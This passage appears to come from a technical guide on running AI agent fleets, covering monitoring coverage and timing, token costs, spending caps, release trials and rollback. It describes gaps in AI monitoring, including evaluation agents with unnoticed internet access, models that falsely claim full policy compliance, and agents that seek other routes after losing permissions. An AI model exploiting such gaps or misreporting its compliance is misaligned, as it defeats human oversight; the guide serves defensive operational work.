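A detection rate applies only to the sessions that a monitor examines. If a monitor covers 60 per cent of the fleet's sessions and detects 95 per cent of the bad ones among them, it finds about 57 per cent of all bad sessions. It finds fewer if bad sessions are more common in the part it doesn't cover.

Anthropic already monitored its internal coding agents, but it admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months, since April. Casar argues that nothing in the company's response to him suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. That seems a fair criticism of the monitoring at the time, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. He also asked whether anyone had collected the evaluations' network logs and who was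 responsible for reviewing them. A rule on outbound connections could have raised an alert without any judgement about the models' intent.

The July review used an agent to search for relevant transcripts, but missed a set from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Even a six-month retention limit might have erased the evidence before then.

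Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The method is affordable because the first scan is simple, but Claude never reviews transcripts without those signs.

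If all model calls pass through a gateway, a platform team can check its monitoring coverage by comparing the session numbers in the gateway's log with those in the monitor's log. Any number missing from the monitor's log belongs to an unmonitored session. Agents run by outside partners may not use that gateway, so the organisation has to ask those partners for their session lists. In each environment, the team can also run a harmless test session that should trigger an alert, and check whether the alert reaches a person.

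### During the session or afterwards

A monitor can prevent harm only if it reacts in time. Wang and colleagues tested this on 96 runs of tasks such as order processing, 72 of which contained a deliberate fault. When they let the agent repair its work after a failed run, 99 per cent of the runs ended with the correct result, but only 50 per cent avoided an unsafe action, the same as without repairs. Adding a monitor that interrupted the agent raised that share to 87.5 per cent. In the remaining cases, the harm was already irreversible by the next check. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 24 runs without a fault, but with so few runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 12 per cent.

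Frequent checks are expensive if the monitor rereads the whole trajectory each time:

| When the monitor reads | Input tokens a day | Compared with the agents' own input |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.08 billion | 4% |
| After every 10 tool calls | 3.4 billion | 12% |
| After every tool call | 29.5 billion | 100% |

Prompt caching would reduce the cost. In the example fleet, ten tool calls take about 13 minutes, which is short enough to stop an agent that is slowly drifting from its task but too long to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

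Live checks also interrupt normal work. A false alarm after a session takes a reviewer five minutes, while one during a session can stop the agent. If the monitor checks each session five times and each check has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it could pause almost 5 per cent of normal sessions. A user who is present can resume a paused session in seconds, but an unattended session that pauses at night may wait until morning. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. Anthropic doesn't use its ordinary cyber classifiers during cybersecurity evaluations, because they would flag the evaluations themselves.

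Rules that check events are cheap enough to run live on every session. Reading the trajectory during the session is worth the extra cost and interruptions for agents that can do lasting harm. For other agents, one reading soon after the session ends is usually enough. Later reviews are still necessary because investigators may need to search old records for something nobody thought to look for at the time, as in Anthropic's case.

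## Cost: what a run consumes and how spending is capped

Model tokens make up most of the cost of running agents, and a monitor that reads every trajectory adds to it. The total depends on how long sessions run, how much of each prompt the provider can reuse from the previous call, and whether anything stops a session that is making no progress.

### The price of one session

In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose the example fleet uses this model, and the 50 calls in a session produce 25,000 output tokens. With 2.95 million input tokens, a session costs

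2.95 × $4 + 0.025 × $20 = $11.80 + $0.50 = $12.30,

and the fleet costs $123,000 a day. An output token costs five times as much as an input token, but output makes up only 4 per cent of this bill because there is so little of it. The imbalance can be greater in practice. At the software company JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found that the median call to a coding agent sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

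In general, a session of n steps processes 1,000n² + 9,000n input tokens, and in a long session the squared term makes up most of the total.

### What caching saves

With prompt caching, the provider stores the first prompt's 10,000 tokens for reuse and charges 1.25 times the input price for them. For the second prompt, it reads those tokens from the cache at a large discount and stores only the 2,000 new ones. Over the whole session, it stores each of the 108,000 distinct tokens once and reads the other 2,842,000 input tokens from the cache.

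On most of Anthropic's models, a cached read costs a tenth of the input price. The session then costs

0.108 × $5 + 2.842 × $0.40 + $0.50 = $2.18.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic now charges only a twentieth, which brings the session down to $1.61 and the fleet to $16,100 a day.

| Steps | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $12.30 | $1.61 |
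| 100 | 10.9 million | $44.60 | $4.18 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $169.20 | $12.32 |

The provider still charges for every cached token on every call, so the squared term gets smaller but doesn't go away. Two 50-step sessions together cost $3.22, about a dollar less than one 100-step session. Splitting a task is therefore worthwhile if the second half doesn't need most of what the agent read in the first.

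A change near the start of the prompt eliminates the saving, because caching requires an exact match from the beginning. If the harness puts the current time in the first line of its instructions, every call stores the whole prompt again at the higher price. The session then costs $15.25, more than it would without caching. The agent's work is unaffected, so nobody is likely to notice until the bill arrives. In the example fleet, 96 per cent of input tokens should come from the cache, and an alert on that percentage would reveal the fault within minutes.

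The cache also expires after five minutes by default. If an approval or a test run takes longer, the provider has to store the context again, which costs about 29 cents halfway through a session. Anthropic offers a one-hour cache at twice the input price, which adds 32 cents per session. It saves money if sessions average more than about one long wait each.

### The rest of the bill

| Part | Amount | Cost |
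|---|---|---|
| Model input | 2.95 million tokens, with caching | $1.11 |
| Model output | 25,000 tokens | $0.50 |
| Sandbox time | 1.1 hours at $0.08 | $0.09 |
| Tool fees | 10 web searches at $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Logging | About half a megabyte | Under $0.01 |
| Monitoring | One reading by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model | $0.05 |
| Total | | $1.85 |

The sandbox price is Anthropic's charge for a running session. Alibaba Cloud charges 0.5 yuan (about 7 US cents) an hour for the same thing. The number of searches is a guess, and some tools cost far more than a web search.

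A tool without a fee can still be expensive if it returns many tokens. Anthropic charges nothing to fetch a web page, but estimates that a large documentation page contains 25,000 tokens. If the agent fetches one on its tenth tool call, the harness sends that page to the model 40 times, which adds 32 cents to the session even with caching.

The monitor's price depends on the length of its prompt. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, and the example session is just over the limit. Leaving the agent's tool descriptions out of the monitor's copy of the session might bring it under the limit, which would cut the fleet's monitoring bill from $540 a day to about $100.

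### Other ways to save

**Shortening the context.** Suppose the harness replaces the history after 25 calls with a summary of 10,000 tokens. The session processes a third fewer input tokens, yet on Opus 5.5 it costs $1.67 instead of $1.61, because the discarded tokens would have been cheap cached reads, while the summary is billed at the output price. A summary half as long would save about 9 cents, but it would leave out more, and the agent might have to look things up again. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4 per cent of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8 per cent, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the lost information. Keeping unnecessary text out of the context from the start is usually safer, for example by having a tool return only the failed tests.

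**Using cheaper models.** Sending easy steps to a cheaper model sounds like an obvious saving, but the cheaper model has no cache of the session. Here is the cost of a single step with 500 tokens of output:

| Model | 26th call (60,000 tokens) | 50th call (108,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, with its cache | 3.2 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, without a cache | 12.5 cents | 22.1 cents |
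| Haiku 5.5, without a cache | 0.6 cents | 5.5 cents |

Sonnet 5.5 has half the list price of Opus 5.5, but switching from Opus to Sonnet for a single step costs four or five times as much as staying on Opus. A router therefore has to take into account what is in the cache. The telecoms company AT&T has built one that does. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* quotes Mark Austin, an AT&T executive, as saying that ready-made routers usually don't, and that in a long coding session it may be better to stay with the expensive model.

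Choosing the model once, at the start of a session, avoids the problem. The whole example session costs about $0.80 on Sonnet 5.5. AT&T also looks for older uses of AI that no longer need a leading model. It estimates that a quarter of its tokens go to uses more than a year old that openly available models could now handle. It also found seven uses, mostly classification, that don't need a generative model.

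AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, up from 8 billion last year, and Austin says costs have stayed relatively flat. *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026) puts the company's savings at "as much as 90%". PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* cites reported savings of up to 56% on coding and some other advanced tasks. Neither source gives an average.

**Batch processing.** Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait for batch processing. This suits work that takes one call per item, such as monitoring finished sessions overnight, provided nobody needs the alerts sooner. It doesn't suit an agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step, and Anthropic's Managed Agents service has no batch mode.

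**Shutting down idle sandboxes** frees memory on an organisation's own machines, but Anthropic already doesn't charge for idle time. It can also slow restarts or lose unsaved files. During a long pause, the cache is a bigger concern than the sandbox, because one expired cache costs as much as three and a half hours of sandbox running time.

### The same task can cost twice as much

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real programming problems, with four attempts per model at each problem. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed by a factor of 30.

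The extra tokens rarely led to better work. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next one and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on problems that they all failed than on problems that they all solved. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when a task exceeds their abilities.

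This makes it hard to set a budget in advance. Experts' estimates of difficulty were only weakly related to the tokens used. The models' own predictions were no better, with correlations of at most 0.39, and they were consistently too low. Newer models may predict better, but this evidence doesn't justify letting an agent set its own spending limit.

Forecasting may be easier once a session is under way. *TokenCast* (2026) predicts how many more tokens a running agent will use. In a replay of recorded sessions, budget control based on these forecasts saved 21.3 per cent of tokens without reducing the share of sessions that finished. A live agent might react differently to being cut off, so the method still needs a trial on real work.

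### Alerts, soft limits and hard limits

An alert notifies someone that spending has passed a threshold, but the session continues. A soft limit triggers a change, such as moving new sessions to a cheaper model or asking the owner for permission, but spending can still exceed it. When spending reaches a hard limit, the gateway refuses the next call.

People often think they have a spending limit when they have only an alert, or not even that. In *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, paid for his coding agent from a prepaid balance. This is normally a hard limit, but his balance was set to add $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out. He discovered the charge when he happened to check a usage dashboard over dinner.

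A fleet needs hard limits at several levels. If a normal session costs $1.85, a $5 limit per session leaves room for ordinary variation. But 10,000 sessions that all reach $5 cost $50,000, so each team and the fleet as a whole also need daily limits. The gateway can enforce these limits only if sandboxes have no other route to a model.

### When 500 sessions pass the same check

The simplest hard limit compares the amount spent so far with the cap before each call. This works for one agent. Suppose the fleet has 50 cents left and 500 sessions check at the same moment. Each finds that there is money left, and each makes a call. Late in a session, a call that misses the cache costs about $0.43 for its input, so together they spend

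500 × $0.43 = $215,

nearly all of it over the cap. That is a little over 1 per cent of the fleet's normal daily bill. With prompts of a million tokens, the largest that Opus 5.5 accepts, the same race would cost $2,000.

Delayed spending figures allow more overspending. If the gateway relies on a total that updates once an hour, the fleet can overspend by an hour's work, or about $670. If a caching fault has driven up spending, that hour costs over $6,000.

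The fix is to reserve the most that a call could cost before making it, and settle the difference afterwards:

```
before the call, as one indivisible operation:
  max = input_tokens × $5/million + max_output × $20/million
  if spent + reserved + max > cap:  refuse
  otherwise:                        reserved = reserved + max

after the call, as one indivisible operation:
  reserved = reserved - max
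  spent    = spent + actual cost
```

The gateway has to check the remaining budget and reserve the money in one operation, or two sessions could still both check before either reserves. For a call with 108,000 input tokens and at most 4,000 output tokens, the gateway reserves $0.62. With 50 cents left, it refuses all 500 calls, so the fleet stays under its cap.

With a working cache, that call actually costs about 4 cents. If 500 sessions made such calls at once, the gateway would set aside $310 to cover about $20 of spending. It will therefore refuse some calls near the cap that would have fit under it, so the harness should wait a few seconds and retry before ending the session.

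The reservation must cover the most a call could cost. The gateway must therefore set the output limit itself and limit the number of web searches the provider can run within one call, because each search adds a fee and more input tokens. A call that times out may still have been charged, so the gateway should keep the reservation until the provider's usage record shows what the call cost.

### Loops, retries and sub-agents

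A spending cap eventually stops a runaway session, but other limits can stop it sooner. An agent that repeats a failing step every 80 seconds for ten hours makes 450 calls and costs about $50 with caching. If a faulty update causes the same loop in 1 per cent of the day's sessions, those sessions cost $5,000 and produce nothing useful.

A step limit directly bounds the squared term. A limit of 200 steps would have ended the looping session after about four and a half hours and $12 of spending. A time limit stops sessions that make few calls but occupy a sandbox, such as one waiting forever for a server to start. Both limits should be based on logs of successful sessions of the same kind, since a limit that suits bug fixes would cut off a large code conversion.

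Retries multiply when several layers each retry failed requests. If a tool's client tries a request three times, the harness tries the tool three times and the agent calls it three times, the service receives 27 requests for one failure. Only one layer should retry automatically, and it should stop at once on errors that retrying won't fix, such as a refused permission.

Sub-agents multiply faster. If each agent can start five sub-agents and the chain can go three levels deep, one session can produce 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. Together they would cost about $250 if each used as much as an ordinary session. Wang and colleagues describe a related failure called a message storm, in which agents send each other so many messages that they exhaust their resources and the task fails. A depth limit reduces the number of sub-agents but doesn't prevent message storms. Having sub-agents spend from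 their parent's budget, instead of giving each a new one, limits the cost of both problems.

### Work that stops halfway

A session that hits a hard limit at its 48th step costs almost as much as a finished one but may leave the organisation with nothing usable. A soft limit at about 80 per cent of the budget can prevent this. When the session reaches it, the harness prompts the agent to commit its changes to a separate branch and write down what work remains. The last 20 per cent of the budget pays for these steps, so the agent mustn't be able to spend it on more attempts.

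Stopping an agent at its spending limit can leave a task half done, which is sometimes worse than never starting it. For example, an agent that has charged a customer but not yet placed the order must either place it or refund the payment. For tasks like this, the platform can reserve enough budget for the whole sequence before the first irreversible step. If that isn't possible, it can refuse new work at the limit but still allow a short list of clean-up actions.

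The platform should also save the sandbox's files and keep the session log, so that a person can approve more money and resume the session. Rebuilding the cache to resume a session at its 50th call costs about 54 cents, a third of the cost of starting again. But if the agent was repeating the same steps without making progress, it will probably keep doing so, and a new session with clearer instructions is a better use of the money.

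### Budgets in 2026

*Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026) reports that Uber had used up its AI budget for the whole year by April 2026. The company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, so someone who uses three tools can spend $4,500 a month. It also provided a dashboard and a way to request more.

The evidence for a much larger figure is weaker. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* repeats an Axios report that an unnamed company spent about that much on Claude after failing to set usage limits. Lichtenberg later wrote that Amazon "reportedly" spent $500 million on AI in a month without caps. This may be the same story, and neither article cites confirmation from the company.

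Some companies encouraged the spending. Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to research by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported in IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*. An internal leaderboard ranked the heaviest users, and some agents reportedly ran for hours just to consume tokens. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's leaderboard has since gone and that Amazon scrapped its own.

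By autumn, caps had become common. Gurman, in *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, reports that Apple cut the limit for some engineers from $300 a day to $200. The monthly figures below assume 21 working days:

| Company | Limit per employee | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | $2,000 |
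| Uber | $1,500 a month per coding tool | $1,500 or more |
| Tesla | $200 a week | $840 |
| Some others in SemiAnalysis's research | $250 or $500 a month | $250 or $500 |

Some Apple employees said that few people had used the full $300, so the cut may save little. Averages also hide a few very heavy users. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites one employee who spent over $150,000 in a month, while the firms that use AI most heavily average about $7,500 per employee. SemiAnalysis says the median company spends far less.

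These caps apply to people, so a scheduled agent uses nobody's allowance unless the platform assigns its costs to an owner, which is another use for the agent registry.

### Cost per accepted result

A cap keeps spending within a budget, but doesn't show whether the money was well spent. Cost per token doesn't either, because a cheap model may use more tokens or fail more often. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. A better measure is

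cost per accepted result = (cost of all sessions + cost of all reviews) / number of results accepted.

Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each session, at $90 an hour, and accepts 80 per cent of the work from Opus 5.5 and 60 per cent from Sonnet 5.5. These rates are invented for the example, which also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens:

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
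| Session | $1.85 | $1.05 |
| Human review | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Share accepted | 80% | 60% |
| Cost per accepted result | $21.06 | $26.75 |

Sonnet 5.5, the cheaper model, costs more overall than Opus 5.5 unless reviewers accept at least 76 per cent of its work. If automatic tests can do all the reviewing, Sonnet 5.5 costs less, at $1.75 compared with $2.31 for Opus 5.5. Cheap models therefore make most sense where a program can reliably tell good work from bad, so that people don't have to read every failure.

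The same reasoning applies to spending more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a company that raised its output of merged code changes 2.09-fold while its spending on AI rose at least 20-fold, so the tokens for each change cost nearly ten times as much. If those tokens used to cost $1, they still cost less than ten minutes of an engineer's time, but if they used to cost $20, they now cost about $190, and the company should want a good explanation.

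Their own study followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. When an engineer's spending doubled, commits rose by only about 10 per cent. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spenders at the 90th percentile used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. Engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the study can't show what the extra spending caused. Some of the spending also paid for work that never becomes a commit. In a separate survey, technical staff had used agents for something other than writing code in 89 per cent of their evaluations.

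Agarwal and colleagues conclude that token spending is useful at most for accounting, and that organisations should judge agents' work by tasks and outcomes. Judging outcomes is harder than counting tokens. Uber's chief operating officer said in May that it was "very hard to draw a line" between AI usage and useful new features. A platform team can at least record whether someone accepted each session's result, and check a month later whether it is still in use. A code change that a colleague reverts after two weeks has required two reviews and should count as a failure.

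## Releases: changing models, prompts and tools across a fleet

Moving a fleet to a cheaper model changes how every later session behaves, even if nobody touches the agents' code, and adding a sentence to the prompt can do the same. If Tuesday's sessions go wrong, the platform team needs to know exactly what changed since Monday.

### What makes up a version

An agent's version is the combination of its model, prompt, harness, tools, permissions and policies. The model picks each action from its prompt and the results of earlier actions, so a change to any of the six can lead to a different action:

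| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer model from the same supplier | The agent interprets an old instruction differently |
| Prompt | A limit on the length of messages | The agent writes worse code |
| Harness | A shorter history | The agent repeats finished work |
| Tools | An MCP server rewrites a tool's description | The agent chooses another tool |
| Permissions | The agent loses write access to a repository | The agent looks for another way to make its change |
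| Policies | A guardrail starts to hold database updates | Unattended sessions wait until morning |

The team can number each combination and write the number in every session's log.

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code's work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
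- On 26 March, the harness began clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent no longer had its reasons for its own edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

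Each change reached different users at different times, so the complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff had been using builds that differed from the public one. InfoQ also reports that Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but her audit shows that customers with session logs can detect a change in a supplier's harness.

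Replacing only the model is no safer. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) gave three openly available models the same rules and memory and ran 5,760 compliance tests. Some swaps changed the agent's decisions considerably, while others made little difference. Every model's output stated that it followed the policy in full, so asking an agent whether it complies is not a useful test.

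A new model can also make part of the harness unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared the end of its context window. Anthropic added context resets, in which the harness clears the context and starts a fresh agent with written handover notes. The resets helped, but they used extra tokens and added delay. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the reset code became what Anthropic calls "dead weight".

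An Anthropic engineer looking for such leftovers first removed much of a harness at once, but could no longer match its results or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could stop dividing the work into short stages, but kept the planning step because the agent built applications with fewer features without it.

### Test tasks

Suppose the platform team wants to move Maya's coding agent to a new model. It first tests the new model on a fixed set of tasks from real work, such as 100 old bug reports with known fixes. Uber tests its code-review agent this way, using real code changes with known bugs, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026). Uber measures cost, delay and timeouts as well as how many bugs the agent finds.

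*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures in the test set and rerunning it whenever the model, prompt or source documents change. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, but they mustn't introduce errors or break rules that the old ones followed.

An average score can hide serious losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public test items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of the items, with its chance of a correct answer falling by at least 20 points. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points, but the fall almost disappeared when the scoring ignored formatting errors. Those errors might not matter to a human reader,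 but they could cause a program that processes the agent's output to fail.

The team should compare results task by task and run each task several times. Xu and Wu cite research on small open models in which a single run per item missed 42 per cent of real changes and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of unchanged items.

The test set also has to be large enough. In *Managed Agents tutorial*, Nowicki (2026) adds a rule to an agent that sorts support tickets, and the agent's score on billing tickets falls from 4 out of 5 to 2 out of 5. With only five tickets, a drop of that size could easily be chance. The rule itself is better evidence of a real problem, because it sends every ticket that mentions API usage to the platform team, and billing customers mention usage too.

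### Replaying past failures

The team then checks whether the new version repeats old mistakes. OpenAI does something similar before releasing a model. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, and has the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that for GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted 92 per cent of the time whether a type of unwanted behaviour would become more or less common. The figure is OpenAI's own and covers only behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

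Replay is harder with agents because the new model may run a command whose result isn't in the log. Instead, the team can restore a sandbox to its state just before the mistake and run the new version from there several times.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a cheaper way to test changes to the code around the model. In one of its incidents, a user wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The software replays the model's recorded order against the new version of the trading tool, and the test passes only if the tool refuses the order. The test makes no model calls, so it can run after every code change.

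Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents with simulated models. They made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests caught every one that let the recorded mistake through. The method can't show whether a new model would make the same mistake, because it replays the model's recorded responses.

### Trial groups

Test tasks never cover everything users ask for, so the team next gives the new version to a random 5 per cent of sessions and keeps the rest on the old one. Both groups should run at the same time, because a difference from last week's results might only reflect a change in users' tasks. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality, so the team must first decide how large a drop it wants to detect.

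Suppose 2 per cent of sessions fail on the old version, and the team wants to notice a rise to 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over a harmless version (the 5% level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). The standard formula uses 1.96 for the first condition and 0.84 for the second:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140 sessions in each group.

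The trial group gets 500 sessions a day, so it needs a little over two days. In that time, a version with the higher failure rate causes about 23 extra failures, whereas a full release would cause 200 a day. Smaller differences take much longer to detect:

| Rise in failures | Sessions in each group | Time for a 5% trial group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | About 45 | About 2 hours |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 | 2.3 days |
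| 2% to 2.5% | About 13,800 | 4 weeks |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | About 2.4 million | 13 years |

These figures assume that sessions fail independently. If one broken repository accounts for many of the failures, the team needs more sessions. The team should also set the trial's length in advance and end it early only after a serious failure. Checking the results daily and stopping at the first significant difference would push the false alarm rate well above 5 per cent.

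A larger trial doesn't help if it lacks the conditions that trigger a fault. The reasoning bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a trial of short, continuous sessions would have missed it no matter how many sessions it included.

The trial is too small to detect very rare failures reliably. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among the 1,140 trial sessions, but would occur about every ten days across the full fleet. Even if the trial has no serious failures, their true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 380 sessions. A successful trial is therefore no reason to relax the permissions, fixed rules and delayed deletion that limit the damage from a rare failure.

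### Wider release and rollback

If the trial goes well, the team can move to 25 per cent of sessions, then to all of them, repeating the comparison at each stage. On Anthropic's service, Nowicki explains, every change to an agent's configuration creates a new numbered version that nobody can alter, and the team can specify which version each session uses. Sessions without a specified version use the latest. Anyone with a key to the workspace can create a version, and the service has no built-in approval step, so Nowicki recommends always specifying a version for production sessions and reviewing any change to that number.

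Rollback then means changing the number back. The team should restore the whole combination, because an old prompt with a new model may be a version that nobody has tested. Rollback also leaves several things as they were:

- **Completed actions.** Merged code, sent e-mails and deleted records stay as the faulty version left them. The version number in the log helps the team find them.
- **Running sessions.** Changing the number for new sessions doesn't stop those already running on the faulty version.
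- **Outside changes.** If a supplier has altered a tool or retired a model, the old combination may no longer exist.
- **Memory.** Notes that the new version saved for later sessions remain, and the old version will read them.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this last problem with two small open models and invented histories. One model was 10 points more accurate with the other's free-form notes than with its own, while the second was 13 points less accurate. Facts stored in a fixed format transferred with almost no change. Repairing the notes without the original history never brought the new model up to 90 per cent of the accuracy it reached with its own notes. Repairing them with the history did so in 34 of 48 cases when switching between the models in one direction. A platform that keeps complete session logs can rebuild an agent's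 memory from them, or at least delete whatever the faulty version wrote.

### Shared templates

Repeating all this work for every team's agents would be wasteful, so a platform can offer a template that supplies identity, logging and limits by default. In the example fleet, a team might have to write only this:

```
agent:     invoice-checker
owner:     payments-team
template:  standard-agent, version 14
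tools:     read_invoice, run_sql
```

The template would add a workload identity, a registry entry, the session log, blocked egress, a $5 spending limit and a 200-step limit. Teams could tighten these settings themselves but would need approval to loosen them.

Uber does something similar for model calls. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by Medisetty, engineers use an ordinary client with a project ID, and the platform adds the controls. Stripe's *Minions* describes how the company builds coding agents from what it calls blueprints, in which some steps are agents and others are ordinary code. For example, an agent writes the change, but a program always checks its style. Teams can write their own blueprints for unusual work.

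A template also lets a mistake reach every team at once, so a new template version should go through the same tests and trial group as a new model. Shared tools carry a similar risk. Any tool Stripe adds to its central server becomes available to hundreds of agents, although each agent requests only a small selection.

The main objection to shared templates is that teams will bypass a platform that slows them down. This is plausible enough to plan for, since a developer with a company card can open an account with a model provider in minutes, but there is better evidence for what happens without a platform. ShiftMag's *Uber Shares What Happens When 1.500 AI Agents Hit Production* lists the lack of a shared way to build agents as one of Uber's three main problems, because teams tended to build separately. It doesn't show how often teams would avoid a slow platform.

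The best answer is to make the official route the quickest. Stripe's agents run on remote development machines that are ready within 10 seconds, with the code already copied. Uber has also made its spending rules less rigid. In August, Medisetty described a single spending tier across all interactive tools, which replaced a separate cap for each tool, with alerts at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of expected spending and quick approval for more. The platform can still strictly enforce a few rules, such as giving production credentials only to registered agents.

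### What companies report

Several companies have published figures for their own fleets:

- **Uber** runs more than 60,000 agent tasks a week, with over 1,500 agents active each month, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*. Medisetty attributes more than 70 per cent of Uber's pull requests (proposed code changes) to agents.
- **Stripe** merges over 1,300 pull requests a week that people have reviewed but that contain no code written by people. Its central server offers nearly 500 tools.
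- **Spotify** reports 76 per cent more pull requests since adopting AI coding tools, in Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. A recent Java migration across its backend services took three days.

All of these numbers come from the companies themselves, and pull requests measure activity more than value. Some are also easy to misread. Spotify has merged over 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, but that total covers several years, and ordinary scripts made many of them before the company had agents. Uber's gateway handles more than 100 million model requests a day, but most of them must come from other uses of AI, because its 60,000 weekly agent tasks would have to make over 11,000 requests each to account for them all.

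Uber runs its agents on a harness that can call any model through the same interface. Because behaviour changes with every model upgrade, it held the model fixed when measuring its savings, and found that its cost per 1,000 requests had fallen by almost 34 per cent from its peak. Uber also uses medium reasoning effort by default, which it considers a good balance of cost and quality for many tasks. Anthropic reversed the same default after complaints. A setting that suits one company's work may not suit another's, which is a good reason for each to run its own tests.

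Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a small internal program that passes tasks to an agent, checks the result and saves the logs. The program lets Spotify switch agents and models without rebuilding the surrounding system. Spotify also finds that agents do measurably worse in parts of its code that follow inconsistent patterns, so standardising the code may improve results without any change to the agent.

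### Hosted or self-run

An organisation can rent an agent platform or run its own. The main differences are these:

| | Hosted | Self-run |
|---|---|---|
| Session data | Stored by the supplier | Stored wherever the organisation chooses |
| Work for the team | Prompts, tools and tests | The same, plus sandboxes, recovery and upgrades |
| Harness updates | When the supplier decides | When the team decides |
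| Choice of models | Often limited to the supplier's | Any model the harness supports |

Customers of a hosted agent service should copy their session logs and prompts to their own storage. Anthropic's *Session operations* describes how customers can retrieve, archive and delete their sessions on Anthropic's hosted service. According to Anthropic, organisations that use its Agent SDK to run agents themselves can keep session state on their own storage and export records to their existing monitoring tools. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes a hosted service that can import an agent's version from a Git repository, so the customer can keep the original there.

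A hosted platform saves a small team months of work on sandboxes and recovery. Running its own platform is easier for a company that already has most of the parts, like Stripe, which built remote development machines for its engineers long before it had agents.

Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* claims that the company's hosted service raised task success by up to 10 points over a simple prompting loop in internal tests on producing structured files. That result is little evidence of how the service would compare with a well-built private harness. A prospective customer can run its own test tasks on both.

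On a hosted service, an agent's behaviour could change while its version number stays the same. Anthropic, for example, designed its service so that it can replace the harness without changing the interface. Customers can detect such changes by running their test tasks every week, even when they haven't changed anything themselves.

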